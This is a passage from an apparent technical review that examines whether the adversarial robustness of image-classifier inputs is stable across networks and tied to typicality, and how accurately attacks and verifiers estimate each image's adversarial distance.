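Liu and colleagues conclude that the score depends mainly on the image and the type of perturbation, and hardly at all on the network's design or the length of training. The first two rows seem to support this, but they conflict with the fourth. Two runs of PGD training on the same network differ by 0.086, so changing the network should not produce a difference of only 0.036. In the comparison of designs, two runs of the same ResNet-18 differ by only 0.019, the same as two runs of ordinary training, although Liu and colleagues say they used PGD there too. One possible explanation is that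 the comparison of designs used the loss on unmodified images. It would then show that the same images are hard for different networks to classify, but not whether the same images are hard to attack.

Even taken at face value, the rho of 0.99 comes from a narrow comparison. ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-34 are two sizes of one design, and both were trained on the same images with the same labels. Agreement between a ResNet and a transformer could be much lower.

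### Training on the extremes

A score that described only one network's quirks should be of little use for training another. Liu and colleagues tested the score's usefulness by training new ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, with the highest loss, or chosen at random. Each set contained 1,000 images per class, and the budget for adversarial training was 8/255.

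With PGD training, robust accuracy depended heavily on which images the network learned from. The network trained on the lowest-loss images kept its robust accuracy on the test set until the end of training. On random images, robust accuracy rose and then declined late in training, a common problem known as robust overfitting. On the highest-loss images, it never rose much above the 10% expected from guessing. Training for 600 epochs, lowering the learning rate and changing the optimiser did not help. The same pattern appeared on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with 20,000 images per set.

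With ordinary or FGSM training, even networks given the highest-loss images did clearly better than guessing, and the choice of images mattered much less. The gap also widened as the PGD budget grew. Liu and colleagues likewise prove that, for a linear classifier with simulated data, training on points close to the other class does more harm as the budget grows.

The training images also affected how sensitive the network was. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. With PGD training at 8/255, the bound was 39 times as high after training on the highest-loss images as after training on the lowest-loss ones. The score therefore captures something that carries over to newly trained networks, but those networks' fragility also depends on the images they learned from, so it is difficult to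 attribute robustness to the input alone.

Mislabelled and ambiguous images could account for part of the effect. Liu and colleagues found both among the highest-loss examples, and a network trained to give a wrong label to every point within the budget around an image will get similar test images wrong. But the high-loss images still helped when the researchers stopped training before the network overfitted. They started with the 10,000 lowest-loss images and added the rest in order of increasing loss, and the best network from each run kept improving.

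### Which images survive AutoAttack?

Pan compares finished networks more directly. In an appendix, Pan scores 500 CIFAR-10 validation images by their survival under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, then compares the networks' resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. The 16 networks that had not suffered catastrophic overfitting were trained with various fast adversarial training methods.

| Orders compared | Kendall's tau |
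|---|---|
| AutoAttack survival on two healthy networks, average over pairs | 0.82 |
| PGD survival on two healthy networks, average over pairs | 0.870 |
| PGD and AutoAttack survival on the same network | 0.984 |
| Baseline from difficulty of classification | 0.79 |
| A network with altered class scores | 0.624 |
| A network after catastrophic overfitting | 0.386 |

For individual pairs of healthy networks, tau ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Switching networks changed the order noticeably, whereas switching from PGD with 20 steps and five restarts to AutoAttack on one network hardly changed it.

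Survival seems to be a yes-or-no result, which would sort the images into two groups instead of ranking them one by one. In that case, with ties corrected and about half the images surviving, a tau of 0.82 would mean that two networks give the same result on 91% of images. If survival is instead a finer score without ties, the same tau means that two networks rank 91% of image pairs in the same order.

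Two of the other tau values suggest that the score was finer than yes or no. On Pan's own networks, about 55% of test images survive 20-step PGD and about 50% survive AutoAttack. Yes-or-no scores with those totals could not have a tau above about 0.92, even if AutoAttack broke every image that PGD did. Five restarts would make PGD stronger, but they would have to close nearly all of the gap between the two survival rates to allow the reported 0.984. On the collapsed networks that Pan describes, only about 7.5% of images survive, which would limit tau for yes-or-no scores to about 0.29, below the reported 0.386. The 500 images may also have been unrepresentative.

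Ordinary mistakes inflate the agreement somewhat. Pan's networks misclassify about 20% of images before any attack, so about two fifths of the images that fail under AutoAttack were already wrong. If two networks made all their ordinary mistakes on the same images, leaving those images out would lower the 0.82, on the yes-or-no reading, to about 0.76. Most of the agreement must therefore come from the attack's effect on images the networks classify correctly.

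### How much is difficulty of classification?

Pan attributes much of the agreement to generic difficulty because the baseline of 0.79 is so close to 0.82. The appendix does not define the baseline, but it is probably the tau between the images' survival and a ranking of how hard they are to classify without any attack. If so, someone who never ran an attack could predict which images survive on a network almost as well as someone who had attacked a different network. This would fit Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that the gap between a network's two highest class scores usually predicts adversarial distance well.

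It does not follow that difficulty of classification accounts for nearly all the agreement. If it were the only thing that two networks' orders had in common, and taus combined like ordinary correlations, the expected agreement would be 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.62. The observed value is 0.82. The partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after removing the part due to a third variable, is

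(0.82 − 0.79²) / (1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.52

So the networks also share a good deal that this measure of difficulty does not capture. Some of this may still be classification difficulty that the baseline measures poorly, for example because it uses only one network's outputs.

The baseline might instead be the agreement between networks about which images are hard to classify. A value of 0.79 would then mean that networks trained on the same data agree about images in general, and that an attack adds little to that agreement. Under either meaning, a high correlation between models is evidence of a special kind of robustness only if it exceeds what unperturbed images already explain.

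Pan also tracked individual images as a network's resistance to ten-step PGD collapsed during training, recording when each previously robust image became permanently breakable. About 16% of them did so at least 100 training batches before the median image. These early images had smaller score gaps when unmodified, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. The order in which images became breakable correlated with the order in a second, independently trained network (Spearman correlation 0.48).

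Pan concludes that the order in which images fail is a property of the images rather than of one training run. A rho of 0.48 supports only part of that claim, since much of the order differed between two networks with the same design, data and training method. Some of the difference is measurement error, because Pan checked the second network a quarter as often. The score gaps transferred between networks better than the rho suggests. One network's gaps correlated with the other's order of failure at a magnitude of 0.45, compared with 0.54 and 0.58 when each network's gaps were matched with its own order.

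### Standard and adversarially trained networks

All 16 of Pan's healthy networks were adversarially trained, and none of Ozbulak and colleagues' seven models were. A stricter test would rank the same images on both kinds of network. Such direct comparisons are scarce. The best available figure comes from Liu and colleagues, whose scores imply a rho of about 0.70 between ordinary and PGD training, compared with 0.92 between two runs of PGD training.

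That drop could come from the loss or the network, because the comparison changes both. One score uses the loss of ordinary networks on unmodified images, and the other uses the loss of adversarially trained networks under PGD. The figure therefore shows how well an image's difficulty for ordinary networks predicts its difficulty under attack for adversarially trained ones, but not whether the same images are fragile for both.

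Pan explains that after catastrophic overfitting, the single-step attack used in training no longer has any effect, so the network in effect trains on unmodified images. Pan's collapsed networks classify about 92.5% of unmodified images correctly, compared with about 80% for the healthy ones, and almost no images survive AutoAttack. In these respects they resemble networks with ordinary training. Their tau of 0.386 with healthy networks suggests that the order changes a lot when adversarial training fails, although having so few survivors would also lower tau.

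The same process may explain why, in Liu and colleagues' results, FGSM training is so close to ordinary training (an implied rho of 0.96) and so far from PGD training. They note that FGSM training did not produce truly robust networks. If those networks collapsed, their FGSM scores would mostly reflect the loss on unmodified images.

Pan's "logit-surgery" network, which has altered logits (class scores before conversion into probabilities), is harder to interpret. Pan lists it among the failures without explaining its tau of 0.624, but describes elsewhere how changing the last layer can widen the gap between the top two scores without changing any prediction on unmodified images. The scores then become so flat around an image that a short attack makes no progress, which is a form of gradient masking. If this happened here, some images would survive because the attack failed, and the order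 would partly reflect where the masking was strongest.

A proper comparison would need each image's adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. Testing at a single budget of 8/255 can't rank images by fragility on an ordinary network, because PGD breaks essentially all of them. Researchers could measure the distances on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one of the same design, then compute the rank correlation between them for images that both networks classify correctly.

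### The input alone, or the input and its models

Robustness cannot be a property of the input alone, because it depends on which classes the model separates. A photograph of a husky may be close to the decision boundary for a model that separates dogs from wolves and far from it for one that separates animals from vehicles. One hypothesis to test is that, for a given set of classes, the same inputs are fragile for any competent model. The alternative is that they are fragile only for a group of similar models trained on similar data, and that the ranking of inputs by fragility would change outside that group.

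Ambiguous images best support the first reading. If a picture could reasonably belong to two classes, every accurate model should have a boundary near it. The close calls in the ImageNet experiment fit this pattern, since their adversarial examples transferred more often between models with very different designs. The ambiguous images among Liu and colleagues' highest-loss examples fit it too.

Other images are fragile because of what a model has learned. Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples transfer when models rely on similar brittle features of the data. To test this, they perturbed images so that a ResNet-50 assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained five other designs on the result. The designs that then scored higher on normal test images, presumably because they were better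 at picking up the features ResNet-50 uses, were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. On this account, a clear image can be fragile for a group of models because they all rely on the same pattern, and robust for a model that ignores it.

Adversarial examples transfer more readily between models of the same family. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that networks in the same family, such as ResNets or DenseNets, have similar robustness. Adversarial examples made on VGG networks transferred well to all the others, but most of those made on other networks transferred only within the family. Ozbulak and colleagues found that each of their two transformers was most vulnerable to examples made on the other, and that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were most vulnerable to each other's. AlexNet was an exception, since examples made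 on the transformer ViT-L fooled it most often.

This evidence concerns perturbations, and two families of networks could need different perturbations yet still be fragile on the same images. But it does show that related networks don't provide independent evidence, and most of the high correlations come from related networks. In one case they are two sizes of ResNet, and in the other they differ mainly in how they were adversarially trained. Raina and Gales's detector did identify images that were attackable for a network it had not seen, but that network was also trained in the ordinary way on the same dataset.

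The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified are specific to one trained network. On an ordinary network, they accounted for most of PGD's successes at the smallest budget. The ranking of the most fragile images could therefore change considerably between training runs, even if the ranking at larger distances were stable.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Agreement is highest between similar networks and falls when the type of training changes. Even two nearly identical networks agree only moderately on the order in which inputs fail. The first reading still explains why some agreement remains across very different designs, and it may hold for ambiguous images.

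Training two networks on separate halves of a dataset would not show whether some images are fragile in themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* points out that models trained on independent samples of the same kind of data are likely to learn the same brittle features. A better test would keep the classes the same but collect each model's training images from a different source, so that a pattern that predicts the label in one collection is useless in the other. Images that stayed fragile for both models would be much stronger candidates.

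## Are robust inputs the prototypical ones?

Even if the order of inputs from fragile to robust were the same for every model, the robust inputs might not be prototypical. Testing this requires a measure of typicality that does not come from an attack. The two works behind the claim that robust inputs are prototypical both compared attack results with people's judgements, and neither used agreement between attacks as evidence.

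### Counting attack steps

Stock and Cisse attacked ImageNet photographs with a repeated version of FGSM. To count as a prototype, an image had to keep its label through ten steps. An image that changed label after one step became a "criticism", meaning an image that fits the model poorly. Elsewhere in the paper, a ten-step attack of this kind cut a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. At those settings, the prototypes would be roughly the most robust tenth of the images that the network classifies correctly.

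Stock and Cisse tested whether these images represent their classes by showing people six images from each of six classes and asking which class another image belonged to. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. They compared their method with random selection, selection by the network's confidence, and MMD-critic, which picks images whose overall statistics match those of the class. Some people saw six prototypes per class, and others saw three prototypes and three criticisms.

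| Method of choosing images | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Random images | 49.8% | – |

The attack-based images did best, but the differences are small for a test with about 1,600 answers. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Robust images alone beat random ones by 5.2 points, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The best set, half of which was fragile images, beat random images by 7.3 points, a gap that chance would produce about one time in nine. In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms lowered the score for the other two methods, although they report that it always helped.

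Some images are fragile because more than one label fits them. In a separate test, Stock and Cisse showed each successful adversarial example, with its new label, to five people. For 22% of the examples, at least four of the five accepted the new label. In one case, the attack had changed a picture's label from "jeep" to "ambulance". An image that fits two labels can be close to a boundary without being an unusual member of either class.

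### Typical or distinctive?

In the same work, the robust images for one class did not represent that class. About 53% of the ImageNet training images for "basketball" show at least one black person, and about 55% show at least one white person. Among the prototypes that Stock and Cisse inspected, the figures were 78% and 44%. Among the criticisms, they were about 20% and 90%. The researchers then found pairs of similar photographs online that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every photograph of a black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels.

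Stock and Cisse suggest that black people may be more common in ImageNet's basketball class than in its other classes. If so, the network learned a feature that distinguishes basketball pictures from the rest, even though only about half of basketball pictures have it. A robust image would then be one with many distinctive features, and it need not be typical.

A classifier with one feature shows the difference. Suppose the feature averages 2 for images of class A, with values spread symmetrically around that average, and the classifier answers "A" whenever the feature exceeds 0. Images with values of 0.5, 2 and 3.5 then have adversarial distances of 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The least robust and the most robust of these are both 1.5 from the average. If almost all the images are classified correctly, adversarial distance has no correlation with closeness to the average.

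If a third class begins at 4, the three distances become 0.5, 2 and 0.5, and the average image is the most robust. Typicality and robustness coincide here because class A has another class on each side. Real classes have many features and many neighboring classes, so they probably fall between these two cases, and the link between typicality and robustness may differ between classes.

### Five scores

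Carlini and colleagues measured adversarial distance instead of counting steps, using either the Carlini–Wagner attack in L2 or a faster but less accurate L-infinity version. Distance is generally more accurate than the number of steps, but takes 10 to 100 times as long to compute. Their other four scores involve no attack.

Holdout retraining measures how much a network's answer depends on having trained on the image. The researchers train a network on one set of images that includes the image, then continue training it at a lower learning rate on a second set that does not. They compare the class probabilities before (p) and after (q) with the symmetric KL divergence:

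Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If a two-class network's probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.08 when they change to 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.54 when they change to 0.6 and 0.4. A small divergence counts as a sign that other images support the same answer. Training the second network from scratch would not work, because random differences between training runs make the ranking unstable.

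The next two scores use an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Ensemble agreement measures how similar the networks' class probabilities for an image are, averaged over all pairs of networks. Confidence is the probability each network gives its own answer, averaged over the networks. The two scores can differ, because networks that are certain of different answers have high confidence but low agreement.

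The last score uses differentially private training, which limits how much any one image can affect the network and adds random noise to each update. The privacy parameter is also written ε but is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A smaller value means stronger privacy and more noise. An image's score is the smallest ε at which networks classify it correctly, provided that at least 90% of the less private networks also do. Rare images should need a larger ε, because the noise hides patterns that only a few training images share.

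Carlini and colleagues describe these scores as stable properties of the training data that do not depend on the network. The scores fit that description partly because the researchers dropped two others that did not. One used the size of the loss gradient, which varied a lot between trained networks. The other used the order in which a network learns its training images, which changed with the network's design.

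### How the scores correlate

Carlini and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensemble agreement and confidence correlated most strongly, as expected, since both summarize the same networks' outputs. Adversarial distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining on the three smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence.

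The strong correlation on the smaller datasets is weaker evidence about typicality than it seems. Carlini and colleagues explain that both scores measure distance to the decision boundary. An attack moves the image towards the boundary, while retraining moves the boundary, possibly past the image. Two such measures can agree even if the images far from the boundary aren't typical.

They suggest that ImageNet is difficult enough for a network's confidence to approximate distance to the boundary. On MNIST, most images get a probability of at least 0.999, even those with wrong labels, so confidence separates them poorly. The ImageNet result therefore resembles Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that the gap between the top two class scores predicts adversarial distance, and it can also be explained without typicality.

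The score based on private training is the least obviously tied to an ordinary network's decision boundary, and it comes closest to measuring whether an image has many others like it. Its correlation with adversarial distance therefore matters most for the argument.

### What people picked

The scores also had to match human judgement. Carlini and colleagues showed 400 people over 100,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each person saw grids of nine random images from one named class and picked either the best or the worst image in each grid. The researchers inserted questions with known answers and excluded the few people who seemed to answer at random.

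For all five scores, people tended to choose low-scoring images as the worst and higher-scoring ones as the best. On MNIST, for example, 25% of the choices for worst image fell in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with 10% expected from random choices. Always picking the most fragile image would give only 61%, because 39% of random grids contain no image from the bottom tenth. If human judgements and adversarial distances followed a two-dimensional bell curve, the 25% would correspond to a moderate correlation of about 0.4.

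The instructions limit what this correlation can mean. People choosing the worst image of a CIFAR-10 aeroplane were instructed to pick one that was not an aeroplane if there was one, and otherwise the one hardest to recognise. Their choices therefore reflect wrong labels and poor legibility. A clear picture of an unusual aeroplane would not qualify, though it is atypical.

People agreed much more about which image was the worst example of a class than about which was the best. In a side study, 50 people saw identical grids and agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% of the time on the best. Random choices would give 11% agreement. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, the two figures are about 0.78 and 0.18. The study can therefore support the claim that many fragile images are poor examples far better than the claim that the most robust images are prototypes.

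Showing one class at a time has the advantage that differences between classes can't explain the choices, though they could still contribute to the correlations between the scores.

### Differences between classes

A prototypical image represents its class, so a typicality score should compare it with other images in that class. Carlini and colleagues ranked all the images in a dataset together, so differences between classes may have inflated their correlations.

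For holdout retraining, Carlini and colleagues published the class make-up of each tenth of the ranking, so we can estimate how much classes matter. The published cells have percent signs, but the totals match the datasets only if each unit stands for a hundred images. If images were spread evenly, each class would make up about 10% of every tenth. The last column gives the share of the variance in rank that lies between classes, calculated after filling in a few missing cells from the row and column totals.

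| Dataset | Largest class in the lowest-scoring tenth | Largest class in the highest-scoring tenth | Variance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 (18%) | 8 (22%) | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shirt (28%) | Trouser (49%) | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat (22%) | Automobile (23%) | 10% |

Suppose adversarial distance ranks the classes in the same order as holdout retraining and equally strongly, but the two scores are unrelated within each class. Their correlation would still be 0.45 on Fashion-MNIST, but only about 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Class differences could therefore explain much of the correlation on Fashion-MNIST, but not a very strong correlation on the other two datasets.

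In the highest-scoring tenth of Fashion-MNIST, about 95% of the images are trousers, sandals or bags, and almost none are shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, coats or dresses. Shirts score low because four other classes in the dataset look like them, so their low scores are poor evidence that few shirts are prototypical.

### Where robustness and typicality part

The 1s in MNIST are the clearest counterexample, because they are fragile even though networks classify them confidently. Holdout retraining also ranks them low, with none of the 6,742 training images of a 1 in the top 30% of the dataset. Yet most people would consider a plain vertical stroke a perfect 1. The 1s may be fragile because they have so little ink that a short extra stroke makes them resemble another digit. Their fragility would then come from the shape of the digit, regardless of how typical a particular 1 is.

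This counterexample applies only to comparisons between classes. A typical 1 can be more fragile than an odd-looking 8, but the most typical 1s could still be the most robust of the 1s. Anyone who uses adversarial distance to find prototypes should therefore rank each class separately.

Carlini and colleagues found further cases by looking for images on which the scores disagree. They combined adversarial distance and holdout retraining into a boundary score, and the two ensemble-based scores into an ensemble score. They selected images in the top quarter by the ensemble score but in the bottom half by both the boundary score and private training. They call these images memorised exceptions, because a network must have learned them individually to be so confident about them.

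The memorised exceptions among Fashion-MNIST shirts include pictures that look like dresses, shorts, T-shirts and pullovers. Those among the sneakers include a large cluster of boot-like shoes that seem indistinguishable from exceptions in the "ankle boot" class. These images are fragile and atypical, which fits the claim that fragile inputs are poor examples. They also show that an attack can reveal odd images that the network classifies confidently, which counts against confidence as a measure of typicality. But many are ambiguous or mislabelled, which may be why they are near a decision boundary.

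Uncommon submodes are small groups of images that look alike but differ from most of their class. Carlini and colleagues looked for them in MNIST by selecting images that ranked in the lowest quarter by private training but in the top half by the other scores. These included every 1 in the training set written with serifs, the short strokes at the top and bottom. Such 1s are rare, but they are correctly labelled and easy to read.

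If serif 1s were also robust, they would be examples of inputs that are robust without being typical of their class. But Carlini and colleagues describe the selection as using the union of the boundary and ensemble scores, so a 1 could qualify through high confidence alone. Only about 12% of all 1s are in the top half by holdout retraining. Many of the serif 1s may therefore be as fragile as other 1s. Comparing their adversarial distances with those of ordinary 1s would show whether they are more robust.

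Carlini and colleagues define "canonical prototypes" as images that rank among the best on all five of their scores, so robustness alone is not sufficient. This excludes images that rank highly on only one or two scores.

### Training on robust images

Prototypes are supposed to summarise a dataset, so a network trained only on prototypes should do well. Carlini and colleagues ordered the training images by adversarial distance and trained networks on slices of 5,000 consecutive images. On MNIST, the most fragile slice gave the highest test accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, the best slice began at the 60th percentile and gave 77%. On Fashion-MNIST, the best slice also came from the middle of the order.

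The results also depend on the size of the training set. The researchers trained networks on growing sets of images, starting with either the most robust or the most fragile. On MNIST, the fragile images were better at every size. The robust images were better in small sets on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the fragile ones were better beyond roughly 10,000 images for Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the most robust images did very well on robust test images, but networks trained on fragile images could classify those well too. Robust images therefore seem easy to classify after almost any training, which does not make them a good summary of the rest.

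Carlini and colleagues also measured the average L-infinity adversarial distance of networks trained on different slices of the data. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust slices had about twice the average distance of those trained on fragile ones. They found no significant difference on MNIST, and attribute this to almost all of its images being good examples. The networks trained on robust slices were about as robust as a network trained on the whole dataset, so the gap may arise more because fragile images harm robustness than because robust ones have any special benefit.

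Wrong and misleading labels probably caused some of that harm. About 10% of the 5,000 most fragile images met the definition of memorised exceptions. In a separate test, giving 10% of the images wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 10%, no matter which slice the network trained on.

The mix of classes could also have contributed, since Carlini and colleagues do not mention balancing the slices. If adversarial distance orders the Fashion-MNIST classes as holdout retraining does, the most robust slice would be almost entirely trousers, sandals and bags. These are easy to tell apart, so a network trained on them could have large adversarial distances regardless of how typical each image is. This explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10, where classes differ less. Liu and colleagues also found a large effect in adversarial training even with equal numbers of images from every class.

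### Other measures of difficulty

Robust images tend to keep their labels when a network is retrained. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), which studies how to copy a network by querying it, applied the five scores to the Fashion-MNIST test set. It counted how many of 90 trained networks gave each image the same label as the network to be copied. Agreement rose with all five scores and was most closely related to adversarial distance and holdout retraining. For the top half of images by either of these two scores, nearly all 90 networks gave the same label.

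This relationship helps predict where networks will agree, but it has a simple explanation that doesn't involve typicality. Each training run puts the boundary in a slightly different place, and an image far from one network's boundary is less likely to fall on the wrong side of another's. Differences between classes are also larger in Fashion-MNIST than in the other datasets, so agreement might be much less closely related to the scores within a class.

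Later work has introduced scores based on how a network processes or learns an image. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock and colleagues proposed one called prediction depth. At each layer, they classify the image by the labels of the training images with the most similar internal encodings. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label matches the network's final answer at every later layer. Images with a small prediction depth tend to have larger adversarial distances. This correlation is more relevant to typicality than one with confidence, because an image with a small prediction depth resembles many others in its class. But such an image is also easy to classify, and the correlation cannot separate typicality from ease of classification.

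*Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) scores an image by how much the gradient with respect to its pixels changes during training. High-scoring images are much harder for a network to learn, and they include a disproportionate number of corrupted or memorised examples. This again links difficulty to bad examples, but it gives little evidence about whether low-scoring images are the best ones.

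The memorisation score comes closer to typicality. It measures how much a network's performance on a training image changes when that image is left out of training. A typical image should have a low score, because the network can learn the same thing from similar images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* extends the idea by comparing this change under ordinary and adversarial training. Training networks with and without each image would take too much computation, so the experiments identify hard examples by how often the network gets them wrong. Liu and colleagues found that a ranking by average error correlated at about 0.95 with one by average loss, the score they used. The error rate is therefore likely to pick out much the same hard-to-classify images as their score did.

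All these scores come from networks, which may share the same biases. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) instead measures difficulty by how long a person must see an image to recognise the object in it. Viewing time could show whether robust images are also easy for people. It would not measure typicality directly, since a person may recognise a clear photograph of an unusual chair at a glance.

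### Testing the inference

Two attacks can agree closely and yet differ in how well their distances predict typicality. If their distances correlate at 0.9 with each other, and the first attack's correlate at 0.5 with people's typicality ratings, the second attack's correlation with those ratings could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation with typicality for each attack, or for the most accurate distances available.

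Stability across networks also cannot show whether an input is typical or the networks share a bias. Many networks trained on ImageNet might have the same basketball prototypes because they all learned the same association with skin colour. This is another reason to compare networks trained on images from different sources.

Showing that robust inputs are more typical requires better human data. The existing study is most informative about images that people find unrecognisable or wrongly labelled. A more suitable study would remove those images, ask people directly how typical each remaining image is of its class, and compute the rank correlation between these ratings and adversarial distance within each class. Because people agree so little about the single best image, each image would need ratings from many people. The study should also test whether typicality predicts adversarial distance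 better than ordinary classification difficulty does, since difficulty already explains much of the agreement between networks.

Even a strong correlation would not show that typicality makes an input robust. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, offers some support for a causal link. It reports that robust accuracy tends to be higher when the images of a class are densely packed, and that adversarial examples are common in sparse regions. A network has few training images to learn from in a sparse region, so its decision boundary could easily pass close to an unusual image. But sparse regions may also contain more ambiguous and mislabelled images, and which regions count as sparse depends on how one measures distance between images.

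An experiment could separate these causes by changing how common a kind of image is in the training set without changing the image itself. Researchers could remove most of the serif 1s from the training set, or add many more, and then measure the adversarial distances of the same serif 1s in a test set. If typicality makes inputs robust, these distances should grow as serif 1s become more common. Each version would need several training runs, because distances also vary by chance from run to run. Removing one training image at a time is not enough. Carlini and colleagues did this on MNIST and found no statistically significant effect on the network's predictions for individual test images.

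## How far can one input's robustness score be trusted?

Comparing robustness with typicality requires an accurate score for each image. The average over a test set can be nearly right even when many individual scores are badly wrong. Most scores come from attacks, which give only an upper bound on the adversarial distance.

### How close attacks come to the true minimum

For a very small network, a computer can find the true minimum perturbation. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for an MNIST classifier with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and 97% accuracy. The researchers used Reluplex, a program that represents the network as a system of equations and inequalities. Given a size and a wrong label, Reluplex either proves that no perturbation up to that size produces the label or returns one that does. For each image, they started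 with the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbation, then used binary search until the largest size ruled out and the smallest size known to work were less than 0.001 apart.

They tried to make an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classify each of ten images as each of the nine wrong digits. The table covers only the searches that finished. It leaves out L1 on the ordinary network, where only 6 of 90 searches finished.

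| Network and norm | Searches finished, of 90 | Average size found by the attack | Average true minimum | Average improvement on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Some individual errors were much larger. In many cases, the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Two images with the same measured distance of 0.20 could therefore have true distances of 0.20 and 0.12.

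If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others too, so running it against every wrong label and keeping the closest result doesn't remove the error. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradients that at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting from random nearby points did not help much. Taking a small step towards the true minimum did help, but that requires already knowing where the minimum is.

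The averages are least informative about the most robust images. On the ordinary network, the attack's L-infinity perturbations averaged 0.042 on images where Reluplex finished and, by subtraction, about 0.078 on images where it ran out of time. The argument about typicality depends on images with large distances, and the attack's accuracy on those is mostly unknown, even for this tiny network.

Exact distances also show how much an image's robustness depends on the model. Across the 35 L-infinity cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. In seven of those cases, however, the minimum distance shrank, by 13% on average. Reluplex proved the minima on both networks, so search errors cannot explain these decreases.

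### The best result of many attacks

On larger networks, where the true minimum is too hard to compute, researchers can compare each attack with the best result from any attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this for each image, using 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting computations of both the output and the gradient.

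Their score, called optimality, compares two curves of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, one for the attack and one for the best-known results. The area under such a curve equals the average distance, if images that the network already misclassifies count as zero. Let D be the attack's average distance, D\* the average of the best-known distances, M the largest best-known distance and ρ the accuracy on unmodified images. Then

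optimality = (ρM − D) / (ρM − D\*)

where any distance above M counts as M. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best-known result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds with a perturbation smaller than M.

A high optimality does not guarantee an accurate ranking. Suppose the network classifies every image correctly and D\* is a fifth of M. An attack whose perturbations are all 20% larger than the best known would score about 95% and still rank the images correctly. An attack that finds the best-known distance for a random four fifths of the images, and twice that distance for the rest, would get the same score but misplace many images.

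The highest score on CIFAR-10 was 97.6% in L-infinity and 92.9% in L2, and no attack reached 100% in any norm. Two implementations of the same attack could differ more than two good attacks did. APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in L1 with its authors' code but 26% with another library's version, which used much of its allowance on restarts. On ImageNet in L-infinity, the authors' code scored 39%, while a different library's version, which used a different loss, scored 97%. A paper that reports an image's distance under APGD should therefore also name the code and settings.

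Cinà and colleagues call their best-known results an empirical lower bound because no attack they tested did better, but these results are still upper bounds on the adversarial distance. Their comparison also leaves out gradient-free attacks, as does the pool that Scionis and colleagues used.

### What a certified lower bound adds

A certified lower bound is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the model's answer. Together with a successful attack, it confines the adversarial distance to an interval. Suppose a verifier and an attack give these results for three images:

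| Image | No adversarial example below | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Q | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.06 | 0.15 |

P is certainly more fragile than Q, because P's interval ends before Q's begins. R's interval overlaps both, so its place in the order is unknown. The attack results alone would have suggested a definite order of P, R, Q.

Exact methods such as Reluplex can shrink the interval almost to a point, but only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations (neuron outputs), according to Ngnawé and colleagues. Faster methods replace the network with a simpler function that is guaranteed to bound its output, but the distance they certify is usually smaller than the true one. Failure to certify an image is therefore no evidence that it is fragile, just as a failed attack is no evidence that it is robust. The shortfall can also vary between images, so ranking them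 by certified distance introduces errors. Even the faster methods struggle with large networks, but where they work, the guarantee holds against every attack in the stated norm, including those not yet invented.

### Attacks that fail together

Gradient masking can make the upper bound far too high, or leave an image without one. The example image for the four-pixel classifier has a result of 0.3 and an L-infinity distance of 0.075. Suppose the model multiplies its class scores by 10,000 before converting them into probabilities. This changes no labels, so the distance is still 0.075. But the probability of the wrong class is now so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero as well.

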